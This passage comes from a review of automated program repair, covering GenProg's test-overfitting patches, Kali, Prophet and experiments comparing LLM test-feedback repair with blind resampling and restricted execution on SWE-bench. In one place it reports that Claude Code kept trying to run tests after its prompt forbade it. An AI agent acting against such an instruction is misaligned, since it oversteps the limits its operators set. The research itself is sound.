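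Most of the 304 implausible patches came from two programs. One was the PHP interpreter, whose test script was written in PHP. GenProg's test harness ran this script on the patched interpreter, so a bad patch could break the script meant to detect it. The harness checked only part of the script's exit code, and that part was zero even when the script crashed, so a crash counted as a pass. GenProg had reported repairs for 28 PHP bugs, of which only 5 had a plausible patch. The other program was the image library libtiff, where 73 of the 78 test scripts checked the exit code but not the image, and 137 of GenProg's 155 patches were implausible. As Qi and colleagues understood it, the library's own developers had written those scripts.

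These patches produced correct outputs on the test suite, so faulty test machinery doesn't explain the deletions. Often, one test exposed a fault in a feature that no other test used, and the patch removed the feature. One libtiff bug was a badly written check for integer overflow, which rejected input it should have accepted. No test contained input that the check should reject, so the patches deleted the check. This reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run arbitrary code. Patches for the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files.

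To see whether better tests would lead GenProg to better patches, Qi and colleagues corrected the test machinery, added their fault-exposing tests and repeated every run that had produced an incorrect patch. The new runs produced 13 patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After the team added two more tests to rule these out, GenProg produced no patches, most likely because its edits usually could not express a correct one. SPR, a later tool from the same MIT group, can express a correct patch for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg's edits can express only 3 of those patches.

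GenProg's poor result was partly due to the benchmark. Qi and colleagues concluded from the project histories that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes in what the program did, so there was nothing to repair. Even among the other 69, GenProg correctly repaired only one.

### A tool that can only delete

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, which can only remove functionality. It deletes a statement, makes a condition always true or always false, or inserts an early return. On the same 105 bugs and with the corrected tests, Kali found plausible patches for 27 and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. For each bug it patched, it had at most 1,700 statement edits to try, and it usually finished within about an hour. Unlike GenProg, Kali did not need a developer to name the file to repair.

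Kali is a useful control because it can only remove functionality. If it does as well as GenProg, then GenProg's evolutionary search contributed little on these bugs, and its reported success rate mostly measured how easily deletion satisfied the tests. Qi and colleagues thought Kali's patches were useful mainly for diagnosing bugs rather than repairing them, because the developers often went on to change the same code that Kali had removed to make the tests pass. Deletion was sometimes the right fix, though. For two of Kali's three correct patches, the developers had also just deleted an if statement.

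### Repairing with one suite and grading with another

Inspecting patches one at a time is slow and depends on the inspector's judgement. Smith and colleagues, whose paper's title introduced the word "overfitting" to the debate, instead used a second test suite to grade thousands of patches automatically. They worked with 778 faulty student submissions to six small C assignments. Each assignment had a few tests from the instructor and a second set mostly generated by KLEE, a tool that looks for inputs that exercise every branch of a reference solution.

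GenProg found a patch that passed the instructor's tests for 59.9% of the faulty programs, but the median patch passed only 75% of the held-out tests. Patches overfitted less when GenProg had more of the instructor's tests to work with. The risk was greatest for programs that already passed most of their tests. Patching them was about as likely to break held-out behaviour as to fix it.

One student's function for finding the median of three numbers shows how this happens. The function returned nothing when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. For this example, Smith and colleagues reversed the roles of the suites and had GenProg repair the function against the generated tests. GenProg produced a patch that returns the third number whenever the first is larger than the second. Only one of the six generated tests had a first number larger than the second.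 Its inputs were 2, 0, 1, for which the third number is the median, so the patch passed all six. But for 6, 2, 8 it returns 8, and for 8, 6, 2 it returns 2. Both cases were among the instructor's seven tests, so the patched function failed two of them, while the student's original had failed one.

With a different random seed, GenProg repaired the same function sensibly by returning the third number if none of the earlier conditions held. Both patches passed every generated test, so the test results did not distinguish the sensible one from the other.

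Smith and colleagues also tried two remedies for overfitting. GenProg's developers had suggested that minimising a patch makes it less likely to overfit to the tests, but minimised patches overfitted as much as unminimised ones. Combining several patches of the same program by majority vote on each output barely helped, apparently because patches generated using a good test suite tended to make the same mistakes.

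The students' final submissions also overfitted, often failing held-out tests, and the difference between their patches and the tools' was not statistically significant. This is only a weak defence of the tools, because the students were beginners working from pass counts alone and the programs were short, with instructor solutions of at most 24 lines. I would not expect the comparison to hold for experienced developers working on PHP or libtiff.

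### Why a larger search space can yield fewer correct repairs

An obvious response to GenProg's failure is to let a tool write more kinds of patches. SPR could add conditions, insert checks and replace values inside a statement. Its successor, Prophet, made the same edits but changed the order in which it tried them, using a statistical model of patches written by human developers. Long and Rinard (2016) counted the correct and the plausible patches available to both tools on the 69 genuine bugs in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*.

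Correct patches were much rarer than wrong patches that passed the tests. Even the largest search space contained no correct patch for 45 of the bugs, and no search space contained more than four for any bug. With its standard settings, Prophet found 2,564 plausible patches in 12-hour runs on the programs other than PHP, of which 7 were correct. For PHP it found 285, of which 18 were correct. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's 8,471 tests, more than ten times as many as any other program in the set.

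They then enlarged the search space by letting the tools edit more statements and build more complicated expressions. The counts below are for Prophet and cover only bugs that had a correct patch somewhere in the space:

| Outcome | Standard space | Largest space |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs with a correct patch in the space | 19 | 24 |
| Correct patch found first | 15 | 6 |
| Wrong plausible patch found first | 4 | 11 |
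| No plausible patch within 12 hours | 0 | 7 |

The larger search space contained correct patches for five more bugs, yet Prophet correctly repaired nine fewer. Some repairs were lost because the search timed out, as the space had grown more than twelvefold and every candidate needed testing. The rest were lost because a wrong patch passed the tests and ended the search before it reached the correct one. More computing power would help with the timeouts, but avoiding the wrong patches would require stronger tests or a better search order.

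The order in which a search tries patches matters a great deal. If a bug has one correct patch and 300 wrong ones that pass every test, a search in random order would reach the correct one first about once in 301 runs. Prophet's standard version reached a correct patch first for 15 of 19 bugs. The tests could not have produced this ordering, because all the plausible patches passed them, so it must have come from the model of human patches.

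### What GenProg's developers had claimed

Le Goues and colleagues defined a repair as a change that makes a program pass a set of tests. They credited this definition to earlier work by Rinard and others, and Rinard later became one of the critics. Under this definition, a patch that deletes an untested feature is still a repair. But for 37 of the bugs, no published patch gave correct outputs on the test suite, so the developers' count of 55 repaired bugs was wrong even by their own definition.

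They had also seen the danger of weak tests. When they left out the test for POST requests, GenProg "repaired" nullhttpd by disabling POST. To check for such damage, they sent 100,000 random requests to each of three patched programs and found no new failures. They also tried ten variations of each original attack, and the patched programs resisted all of them. These checks provided held-out evidence for only three security faults, and the researchers acknowledged that random inputs suit such faults better than ordinary bugs.

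They thought deleting code was sometimes reasonable. One patch stopped an attack on PHP by disabling the replacement of single characters in text. They argued that losing a feature can be acceptable if it closes a security hole, and a replay of 12,375 requests to a university room-booking system showed little harm. I find this persuasive for an emergency measure on a server under attack, but much less so for a count of repaired bugs.

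The systematic study stated that developers must inspect the patches before using them. It also suggested that GenProg's repairs were "often functionally equivalent to the human patches", generalising from the two it described. Qi and colleagues confirmed that one of those two was correct and noted that GenProg had produced the other with the help of human annotations.

The exchange seems to have been fairly cooperative. GenProg's developers had published their patches and test machinery, which made it possible to re-run them, and Weimer commented on a draft of the critique. Le Goues co-authored the study by Smith and colleagues and a later one by Le, Thung and colleagues (2018), which examined semantics-based repair. In this approach, a tool analyses the program's execution to work out what the faulty code should compute, then constructs code to match. Although this is a more principled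 way of constructing patches, they still overfitted, because the tests were still the only statement of what the program should do.

### What carried over to language models

Language-model tools kept the loop and the tests as its oracle, so they can overfit in the same way, but they seem to do so less. With GPT-4o, about four in five of PracRepair's apparent repairs were correct, compared with 2 in 18 of GenProg's. The comparison is rough because the bugs were different and PracRepair received the exact faulty lines, but the gap is large. Part of the reason, as with Prophet, is probably that a model trained on human code is more likely to propose the kind of change a person would make.

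GenProg's record also gives an early reason to doubt how much test feedback contributes. Its search received only a score from the tests. Most of the 105 bugs had a single failing test, so the score had few steps between the faulty program and a repair. Qi and colleagues argue that this can reduce evolutionary search to random search. RSRepair's developers had reported that random search found patches faster than GenProg and in fewer trials. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, RSRepair (under its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) found a patch in 31.1% of runs and GenProg in 25.9%, though GenProg repaired slightly more distinct programs. The tools differ in other ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of feedback. A language model's evidence bundle also contains much more than a score.

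Unlike GenProg, language models are not limited to reusing existing statements. Qi and colleagues cite a study of more than 7,000 changes by human developers, in which existing lines of code were enough to build only 3% to 17% of the changes. GenProg could have repaired the parcel code only if the carrier's program already contained a suitable line with `ceil`. A language model can write that line itself, and it can just as easily write `5 + max(0, round(w - 2 + 0.01))`.

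## Experiments on whether test feedback beats a fresh attempt

A model that has failed a task may succeed if it tries again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. So if a repair loop's success rate rises from 30% on the first attempt to 83% after five, the feedback may not have helped.

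Blind resampling, in which the model sees only the original task, controls for this if it gets the same budget. The controller still runs the tests on every new program and stops when one passes, so both methods benefit from the tests.

### Counting attempts, tokens and disagreements

Researchers usually measure resampling by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts passes. To estimate it for a task, they draw n attempts, count the c that pass, and compute

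`pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)`

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If 3 of 10 attempts pass, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%. The result for a benchmark is the average over its tasks.

An experimenter has to measure pass@5 by resampling because the average success rate doesn't determine it. If the model has a 30% chance of solving each task per attempt, pass@5 is about 83%. If it instead solves half the tasks with probability 0.6 per attempt and can't solve the rest, the average for one attempt is still 30%, but pass@5 is only about 49%.

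"The same budget" can mean the same number of attempts or the same number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Suppose a program takes 100 tokens and a repair takes 250, because the model explains the failure before rewriting the code. One program and four repairs make five attempts but use 1,100 tokens, enough for eleven fresh programs. If each fresh program has a 0.3 chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 83% with five programs and 98% with eleven. Repair therefore has to beat 83% if the budget counts attempts and 98% if it counts tokens. Neither figure includes the tokens the model reads in the longer prompts that feedback requires.

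When two methods work on the same failures, McNemar's test looks only at the cases where they disagree. Suppose method A repairs 30 of 100 failed programs and method B repairs 24, with 20 in common. A alone repaired 10 and B alone 4, a split of 10:4. If the methods were equally good, each of these 14 cases would be a coin toss, and A would win 10 or more of them 9% of the time. But if A also repaired everything that B did, the split would be 6:0, which has a probability of 1/64, or 1.6%. The totals are the same in both cases, but the second is much better evidence for A. For a split of b:c in favour of A, the one-sided probability is

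`p = Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), summed over k from b to b + c`

A two-sided test doubles the p-value. Researchers who run several tests also raise the p-values, often with Holm correction, because more tests give more chances for a result to look significant by luck.

### Early results with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repair with resampling on short Python problems from HumanEval and the harder APPS, using Code Llama 13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The model wrote one or more programs, and for each failure it received the error message, explained what was wrong and wrote a repair. A run with n programs and r repairs of each counted as n + nr attempts, and its success rate was compared with pass@k for resampling, where k = n + nr.

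Repair improved modestly on resampling, raising GPT-4's pass rate on APPS by up to 8% and Code Llama's on HumanEval by up to 10%, both relative to the pass rate from resampling. In several settings, especially with small budgets, repair did no better than resampling or did worse. GPT-3.5 gained up to 34% on the hardest APPS problems but very little on APPS as a whole. The overall trends were the same when Olausson and colleagues measured the budget in tokens.

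Repair worked better when it started from many different programs. With GPT-4 on APPS, generating ten programs and repairing each once succeeded 1.05 times as often as generating 20 fresh programs. Generating two programs and repairing each ten times succeeded 0.97 times as often as generating 22 fresh ones. A larger set of first attempts is more likely to include one that is nearly right, and repeated repairs rarely fix a program that is far from correct.

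Olausson and colleagues suspected that self-repair was limited by the model's explanations of its own errors. When a stronger model wrote the explanations, repair beat both resampling and ordinary self-repair at every budget. They then asked 16 programmers to explain the faults in 40 failed GPT-4 programs. GPT-4's repairs passed 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% of the time with the human ones. Of GPT-4's 80 explanations, 32 were plainly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones.

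The error messages stayed the same in these experiments, so the gain came from the explanations. Some of that gain may reflect knowledge of how to solve the problem rather than a more careful reading of the test results, because a stronger model or an experienced programmer has more of that knowledge and can pass some of it on.

### Anchoring on a failed attempt

Seeing a failed program can also do harm. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The tasks were the 378 small Python problems of MBPP+. After a failed first attempt, the model had up to eight retries under one of four conditions:

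- Blind resampling: the model sees only the original task.
- Placebo: it also sees its failed program and a notice that the program is incorrect.
- Feedback: it sees the failed program with the failing input, the expected value and the observed value.
- Reflection: it sees the same feedback, with an instruction to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting the program.

| Share of tasks solved | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
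|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 0.566 | 0.598 | 0.709 |
| Blind resampling | 0.749 | 0.778 | 0.820 |
| Placebo | 0.688 | 0.709 | 0.802 |
| Feedback | 0.688 | 0.735 | 0.810 |
| Reflection | 0.688 | 0.743 | 0.828 |

At 1.5B, blind resampling improved on the first attempt by 18.3 points and retrying with feedback by 12.2, so the model would have done better without seeing its failure. The placebo scored about 6 points lower than resampling at 1.5B and 7 points lower at 3B, and both differences were statistically significant. At 7B, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Reflection was slightly ahead there, but it used 2.5 times as many output tokens as resampling.

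Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a solution already seen. When the model saw its failed program, 33% to 68% of its retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling. For example, a model that sees the parcel code with `floor` may well keep the `floor` and change something around it.

The longer prompt could also have confused such small models. To test this, Verma added two solved problems from other tasks to the first-attempt prompt. This made no significant difference, and any effect was at most about 3.5 points either way. The loss from seeing a failed program also appeared in a second model family, DeepSeek-Coder, and without the numerical compression Verma had used to fit the models onto a small graphics card.

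Weaker models lost more under the placebo. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B solved 20% of tasks at the first attempt and lost 13.8 points, while Qwen 7B solved 71% and lost 1.9. Verma reports a correlation of 0.96 between first-attempt success and the size of the loss, over six configurations, and attributes it to the poorer quality of weak models' failed programs. But weak models also lose more partly because they have more failed tasks on which to lose points. As a share of the tasks that failed at first, the loss was about 17% for both DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Qwen 3B but about 7% for Qwen 7B, so something besides the number of failed tasks does seem to improve at that size.

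İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, studied even smaller models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, on harder cases. Each of the 290 cases paired a model with a HumanEval+ or MBPP+ task for which none of the model's eight earlier attempts had passed all the visible tests. Each condition allowed four more attempts, and a case counted as solved only if a single program passed both the visible tests and a further set that never appeared in a prompt. When a prompt included failed code, it was the program that had passed the most visible tests so far.

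| What the model saw besides the task | Cases solved, of 290 | Average prompt length, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 26 | 406 |
| An instruction to write a corrected, different solution | 23 | 478 |
| Up to six failing tests, without the code | 15 | 655 |
| Failed code | 8 | 1,290 |
| Failed code and generic advice | 11 | 1,476 |
| Failed code and up to six failing tests | 26 | 1,483 |

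All the prompts with failed code also contained the instruction. Blind resampling beat the prompt with only the instruction and failed code by 25:7. The instruction by itself made no detectable difference, and the prompt with only the instruction beat the one that added failed code by 19:4. This suggests that the failed code caused the harm, although İşcan notes that adding code also makes the prompt longer. Verma's check with solved examples makes length a less likely explanation, but it tested first attempts and used somewhat larger models.

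### Does the content of the feedback matter?

İşcan's results suggest that test feedback beats a fresh attempt. The model solved 26 cases when it saw failed code with the failing tests, but only 11 when generic advice replaced the tests. Both prompts used the same layout and number of bullet points. The model solved 22 cases only with the tests and 7 only with the generic advice (p = 0.004 after correction).

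Yet the useful information only made up for the harm from the code. Code with failing tests and blind resampling each solved 26 cases, six of which were solved by both methods and 20 by only that method. Two separate runs of blind resampling might overlap just as little, so that comparison is needed as a control before concluding that the methods suit different problems and that a loop should use both.

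İşcan looked for such a pattern after the experiment. Feedback solved ten more cases than resampling where the best failed program had passed at least a third of the visible tests, and eight fewer where it had passed none. One plausible explanation is that a nearly correct program is worth editing, but in later experiments on such programs, feedback containing the code or a trace of its execution did no better than a placebo. The main comparison, between failing tests and generic advice, also went the other way in a separate sample of 60 cases. The two disagreed on only four cases, split 1:3, which is too few to overturn the main result but makes it less secure than its p-value suggests.

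Verma found no significant difference between feedback and the placebo at any model size. Both Verma and İşcan tested Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B on MBPP+. In İşcan's study, the model solved 6 of 47 cases when given failing tests and 2 when given generic advice, while in Verma's it solved the same number with feedback as with the placebo.

Several differences in design could account for this. Verma included every task that the model failed once, and the model could solve many of these on another try whatever the prompt contained. İşcan kept only tasks that remained unsolved after eight attempts, so the information in the prompt could make more difference. İşcan also showed the model the best program so far and up to six failing tests, and scored the result partly on tests the model had never seen. Verma scored programs on the same test suite that supplied the inputs quoted in the feedback, which if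 anything should have favoured feedback.

The results may also conflict less than they seem to. With the 3B model, Verma's feedback beat the placebo by 2.6 points, or about 10 of the 152 tasks that had failed at first. That is 7% of the failures, compared with 5% for İşcan (15 extra cases out of 290). Verma's experiment was too small to distinguish an effect of this size from chance, though the exact tie with the 1.5B model is still evidence against an effect.

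A comparison with larger models supports the view that the content of feedback matters. *FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4 and Qwen2.5-72B) a single attempt to repair each of 572 faulty programs.

| Feedback with the faulty program | Programs repaired, average of five models |
|---|---|
| Test results, code-checker warnings and expert advice together | 63.6% |
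| Expert advice | 62.9% |
| Test results | 57.9% |
| "The code is wrong. Please fix it." | 53.1% |
| Code-checker warnings | 49.2% |
| Advice from a model without the solution | 48.8% |

Test results beat the bare message for all five models, by 4.8 points on average. The "expert" was a language model that had seen the correct solution, so its high score isn't evidence about test feedback. When the same model hadn't seen the solution, its advice was worse than no advice, which fits Olausson and colleagues' finding that models often misdiagnose failures.

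Dai and colleagues had no resampling condition, so their figures don't show whether any of this feedback beats a fresh attempt. Their faulty programs also favoured repair, because many were correct solutions to which the team had added a small error, and the right way to fix those is to stay close to the existing code. Verma's models, by contrast, had to work from their own failed attempts, where the whole approach could be wrong.

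### The same information before and after a failure

In experiments with Strudel, a language for writing music as code, Ding (2026), in *Executable but Wrong*, separated telling a model what its program got wrong from telling it the requirements in more detail. Ding put the requirements that a program can check, such as a piece's tempo and the timing, pitch range and number of its notes, into a structured specification called a contract. In one example, the request called for a kick drum on every quarter of a cycle. The code ran without errors but played each beat an eighth of a cycle late.

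Ding tested two kinds of feedback on 600 failed programs: a general failure message and detailed feedback drawn from the contract. The detailed feedback included the broken requirement, the note that broke it, the expected value, the responsible code and the requirements that the program already met. Each method had three attempts. GLM-5.2 repaired 31 programs with the general message and 96 with the detailed feedback. DeepSeek V4 Pro repaired 26 with the general message and 115 with the detailed feedback.

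In a separate experiment, four models wrote programs from scratch. They met all the requirements 23.2% of the time when they saw only the request, and 18.7% when they also saw a correct contract. The request already stated the same requirements in words. Ding suggests, though only as a post hoc explanation, that the models had to reconcile two versions of one specification. İşcan's models solved fewer cases when given failing tests without the code than with resampling. They may have had a similar difficulty, since those tests amount to extra examples of the specification.

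After a failure, the contract provides new information about which requirement the program broke. It is less clear which part of the feedback helped. In a third experiment, with one attempt per program, models repaired 85.0% of simpler faults when the feedback omitted both the offending note and its place in the code, and 84.2% when it included both. Ding's repair experiments also had no resampling condition. However, general feedback repaired only about 5% of the programs with the same number of attempts, so the gains from detailed feedback are too large to be explained by an extra attempt.

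### Rewriting only the suspected lines

If a model tends to stick to its failed program, one remedy might be to delete the faulty lines and have it fill the gap. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, tried this with models of 24 to 32 billion parameters. To choose the lines, Jha ran the tests and gave each line ℓ an Ochiai score, a standard measure of suspicion in fault localization:

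`s(ℓ) = n_f(ℓ) / √(N_f × (n_f(ℓ) + n_p(ℓ)))`

Here n_f(ℓ) and n_p(ℓ) are the numbers of failing and passing tests that execute the line, and N_f is the total number of failing tests. Suppose the parcel code had a separate line for parcels above 2 kg. Only the failing test at 2.5 kg and the passing test at 3 kg would execute it, so its score would be 1/√(1 × 2), or 0.71. A line that all four tests execute would score 1/√(1 × 4), or 0.5. But the actual parcel code computes the fee in a single line that every test executes, so the scores can't help locate the fault.

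Jha began with 488 failed first attempts by three models on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and the harder LiveCodeBench problems. The visible test results were enough to locate a suspect passage in only 44 of them (9.0%). In 212 cases the program passed every visible test and failed only held-out ones, so an ordinary repair loop would have accepted it without calling the model again.

To get enough cases for a comparison, Jha also let the localizer read the held-out tests, which a real repair loop would not have. This raised the number of cases to 177. In most of the cases still excluded, the highest-scoring lines made up more than 60% of the function. Jha then made 16 attempts at each of the 177 cases with each of three methods: blind resampling, rewriting the suspected lines, and rewriting an equally long passage chosen at random.

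Resampling, which makes a fresh attempt, succeeded 10.1% of the time, compared with 4.4% for rewriting only the suspected lines. Of the 43 cases that only one method solved, resampling solved 40 (two-sided p = 3 × 10⁻⁹). The advantage was clear for both Qwen models but not for Gemma 4, where resampling solved one such case and rewriting solved two. Jha then added a fourth model, Mistral Small. Of its 62 cases, 25 were solved only by resampling and none only by rewriting.

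The suspected lines seemed to be better targets than random ones, by 11:1 across the three original models, but Jha treats this as suggestive because no single model showed a significant difference. On the 44 cases that the visible tests could locate, resampling led by 10:2, which was not significant after correction. The strong result therefore depends on tests that a repair loop would normally lack. Those extra tests should have helped the localizer, which makes its worse performance more striking, but the cases they added may differ from those a real loop would see.

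A local rewrite took 21.7 tokens on average, while a complete program took 371.1. Sixteen local rewrites therefore used slightly fewer tokens than one fresh attempt. Together they solved 6.8% of the cases, fewer than the 10.1% that a single fresh attempt solved.

In 48.9% of the local rewrites, the model wrote back exactly the lines that Jha had removed, apparently because the surrounding code came from the same model and led it to the same mistake. Removing five lines instead of the typical one reduced these exact repetitions to below 5%, but resampling still did better than local rewriting.

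Jha's experiment tests the use of test results to decide where to edit, and it provides little evidence about the rest of an evidence bundle. The test results were used to select the lines to replace, but the model filling the gap did not see the failing input or the expected value, and it couldn't change anything outside the gap. An ordinary repair loop has neither restriction. These restrictions may explain why resampling won so clearly here with models of around 30 billion parameters, while Verma found a tie at 7 billion.

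### Comparisons that favour feedback

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, found some advantage for ordinary repair with larger models. On HumanEval, each method had up to five attempts:

| Model | Repair | Resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |

This fits the trend in Verma's results, but the differences are small: the 2.4-point difference for Llama 3.3 70B is four problems. The methods also used different temperatures, which control how randomly the model chooses its words. Arimbur set the temperature to 0 for repair, so that the model always chose the most likely next token, and to 0.8 for resampling. Blind resampling needs some randomness because otherwise the model would write the same program every time. A fair comparison would use the same temperature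 for both kinds of retry, as Verma did.

Arimbur also reports that repair used fewer tokens than resampling with the 70B model, 112,000 compared with 231,000. But repair stopped on each problem at the first success and made about 236 calls to the model, while resampling drew five programs for each of the 164 problems, which took 820 calls. If resampling had also stopped at the first success and had needed a similar number of calls, it would have used roughly 66,000 tokens, fewer than repair.

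Feedback may help most when it contains something the model could not easily guess. In a small trial on 50 LiveCodeBench problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none at the first attempt and eight after up to four repairs. The trial had no resampling run for comparison. Arimbur attributes the initial zero partly to the required input and output format. An error message can reveal a formatting mistake that a model might repeat without it. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) lists format correction among the effects that can inflate the apparent value of feedback. That is fair if the question is whether models can diagnose faulty logic, but correcting the format still counts as a repair for someone who just needs working code.

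### Training a model to use test results

Most of these experiments used models that had not been trained specifically to repair code. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether such training could change the result. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Llama 3.1 models had up to three attempts at each programming-contest problem and saw the results of the visible tests after each failure. A model earned the reward only if its final program passed both the visible tests and a held-out set.

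The figures below are for new contest problems, with a limit of three attempts either way:

| Model | Independent attempts | Attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before training | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after training | 30.3% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, no added training | 25.3% | 24.3% |

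Feedback made little difference or slightly hurt results before training, but after training it added 6.3 points for the smaller model and 9.8 for the larger. Gehring and colleagues observed that the untrained models often returned the same program despite a message pointing out the error, much as Verma's models did. The trained models made larger changes.

These runs used a temperature of 0.2, which puts independent attempts at a disadvantage because they tend to be similar. Gehring and colleagues repeated the comparison at a temperature of 1.0 with larger budgets. The trained models still did better with feedback, and five attempts per run gave the best results. Without the training, the 8B model mostly did best with independent attempts.

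Larger changes might have helped even if the model had ignored the test results, by producing more varied programs. To check this, Gehring and colleagues replaced the real feedback with test output from a faulty solution to an unrelated problem. The loop still stopped when a program passed the visible tests. The trained models repaired fewer errors, and their success rate in a single run fell further behind the rate with real feedback as the number of allowed attempts grew. So they had been using the content of the feedback. But the irrelevant feedback did much less damage when each problem had ten runs and only one needed to succeed, because varied guesses could then find many of the same solutions.

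This is the best evidence that a model can learn to use test results. It also limits how far the small-model results generalize to other models, because training can apparently reduce anchoring on a failed attempt. Newer coding models, if trained in a similar way, may get more from feedback than Verma's or İşcan's did.

### Short functions and mostly small models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short, self-contained programs, usually a single Python function. Verma and İşcan, who isolated the parts of the feedback most carefully, used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and Jha's largest model had 32 billion. None of these comparisons with blind resampling used a frontier model of late 2026, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now several generations old.

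Repeating these experiments with a current frontier model would be difficult because it would fail too few of the tasks. On LiveCodeBench, Jha's three original models left 122, 46 and 13 usable failures, in order of increasing ability. With 13 cases or fewer, even a large advantage for one method could look like chance. A new experiment would need much harder problems or much longer programs.

A fresh attempt also discards more correct work when the program is longer. Starting again on a ten-line function loses little, since the model can easily rewrite the correct parts. In a large repository, a failed patch may contain hours of correct work and one small mistake, and blind resampling would discard all of it. An agent working there can also learn from running code in ways other than test feedback, so experiments that prevent it from running code are a separate test.

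## Experiments with agents that repair whole repositories

Since SWE-bench hides its grading tests, a coding agent has to rely on the repository's existing tests, tests of its own, and small scripts that print what the program computes. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, studied 7,745 public records of SWE-bench attempts by four agents and twelve models and counted an average of 8.8 test runs per task. The averages ranged from 2.0 for mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.2 to 18.7 for OpenHands, another open-source agent, with Claude Sonnet 4. Lin and colleagues then restricted these runs to find out how much they contribute.

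### Repair without running the code

The experiment used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source agent OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Each agent attempted the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Lite and the first 100 of SWE-bench Verified under five levels of access, which made 3,000 attempts in all:

- Prohibited: the prompt forbids running tests or project scripts, and the environment lacks the project's dependencies.
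- Quota of 1 or 3 (two levels): the agent has one or three points to spend, and a test run costs one point.
- Budget-guided: the agent may run anything, but the prompt reminds it that each run has a cost.
- Unrestricted: the prompt sets no limit.

At every level, the agent could still read, search and edit the code over many turns. The experiment therefore removes execution and keeps the rest of the agent's loop. The table gives the number of tasks resolved out of 100:

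| Agent and task set | Prohibited | Quota 1 | Quota 3 | Budget-guided | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

The two commercial agents scored an average of 1.25 points higher with unrestricted access to execution than with none, and the difference was not significant in any comparison. Without execution, Claude Code used 56% fewer tokens on Lite and 62% fewer on Verified, and it finished in about half the time. Codex used several times as many tokens as Claude Code, and removing execution reduced its token use by only 14% on Lite and 1% on Verified.

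OpenCode did best when limited to one test run. It produced a patch for 74 of the Lite tasks under that limit but only 50 with unrestricted access, apparently because test output filled its model's context window.

When the prompt prohibited running tests, Claude Code still tried to run them about 0.8 times per task and got a usable result about 0.4 times, compared with about five times when unrestricted. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the Verified tasks with the test commands blocked. Claude Code resolved 63, one fewer than with the prompt alone, so the prohibited test runs don't explain the small gap.

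### How much the small gap proves

On Verified, Claude Code solved nine tasks only with execution and six only without it. This difference isn't statistically significant, but it may still be real. When results differ on 15 tasks, McNemar's test requires a split of at least 12:3, or a difference of nine tasks, for significance, so it would usually miss a true gain of four or five points.

Lin and colleagues also ran an equivalence test to check whether they could rule out a difference of more than five points. They could do so in only one of the six rows, Codex on Verified. The four commercial rows combined give a split of 21:16 in favour of execution. Assuming these attempts are independent, that split is consistent with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about four. A large benefit is therefore unlikely for these agents on these tasks, but a modest one is quite possible.

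The models may also have memorized some of the fixes during training, since the fixes were public long before the experiment. A model that has memorized a fix has less need to run anything. To check for this, Lin and colleagues compared the patches each agent wrote with and without execution. The two patches were identical in only 24% of cases for Claude Code, 14% for OpenCode and 1% for Codex, so word-for-word recitation was not the main explanation. But a model can memorize what a fix does and still write it differently each time.

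They also point out that Qwen2.5-Coder's training data ended before SWE-bench Verified came out. This does little to rule out that the model saw the fixes in training, because Verified is a selection from the original SWE-bench of 2023, and the fixes are older still. OpenCode also resolved so few tasks that its results could hardly have shown a benefit.

The choice of tasks also limits the result. The first 100 tasks on a list are not a random sample, and if the list is ordered by project, the first few projects will dominate. Lite and Verified overlap, so there may be fewer than 200 distinct tasks. The experiment also left out the kinds of work where Lin and colleagues expect execution to matter more, such as improving performance or finding security flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are now well behind the best models. Newer models might gain less from execution because their first patches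 are better, or more because they use the results better.

The experiment's most important limit as evidence about build-test-patch loops is that the agents received no failing test. They had to arrange their own feedback, so the experiment measures the value of that feedback, which may be much lower than the value of a good test.

### Why the agents' own checks helped so little

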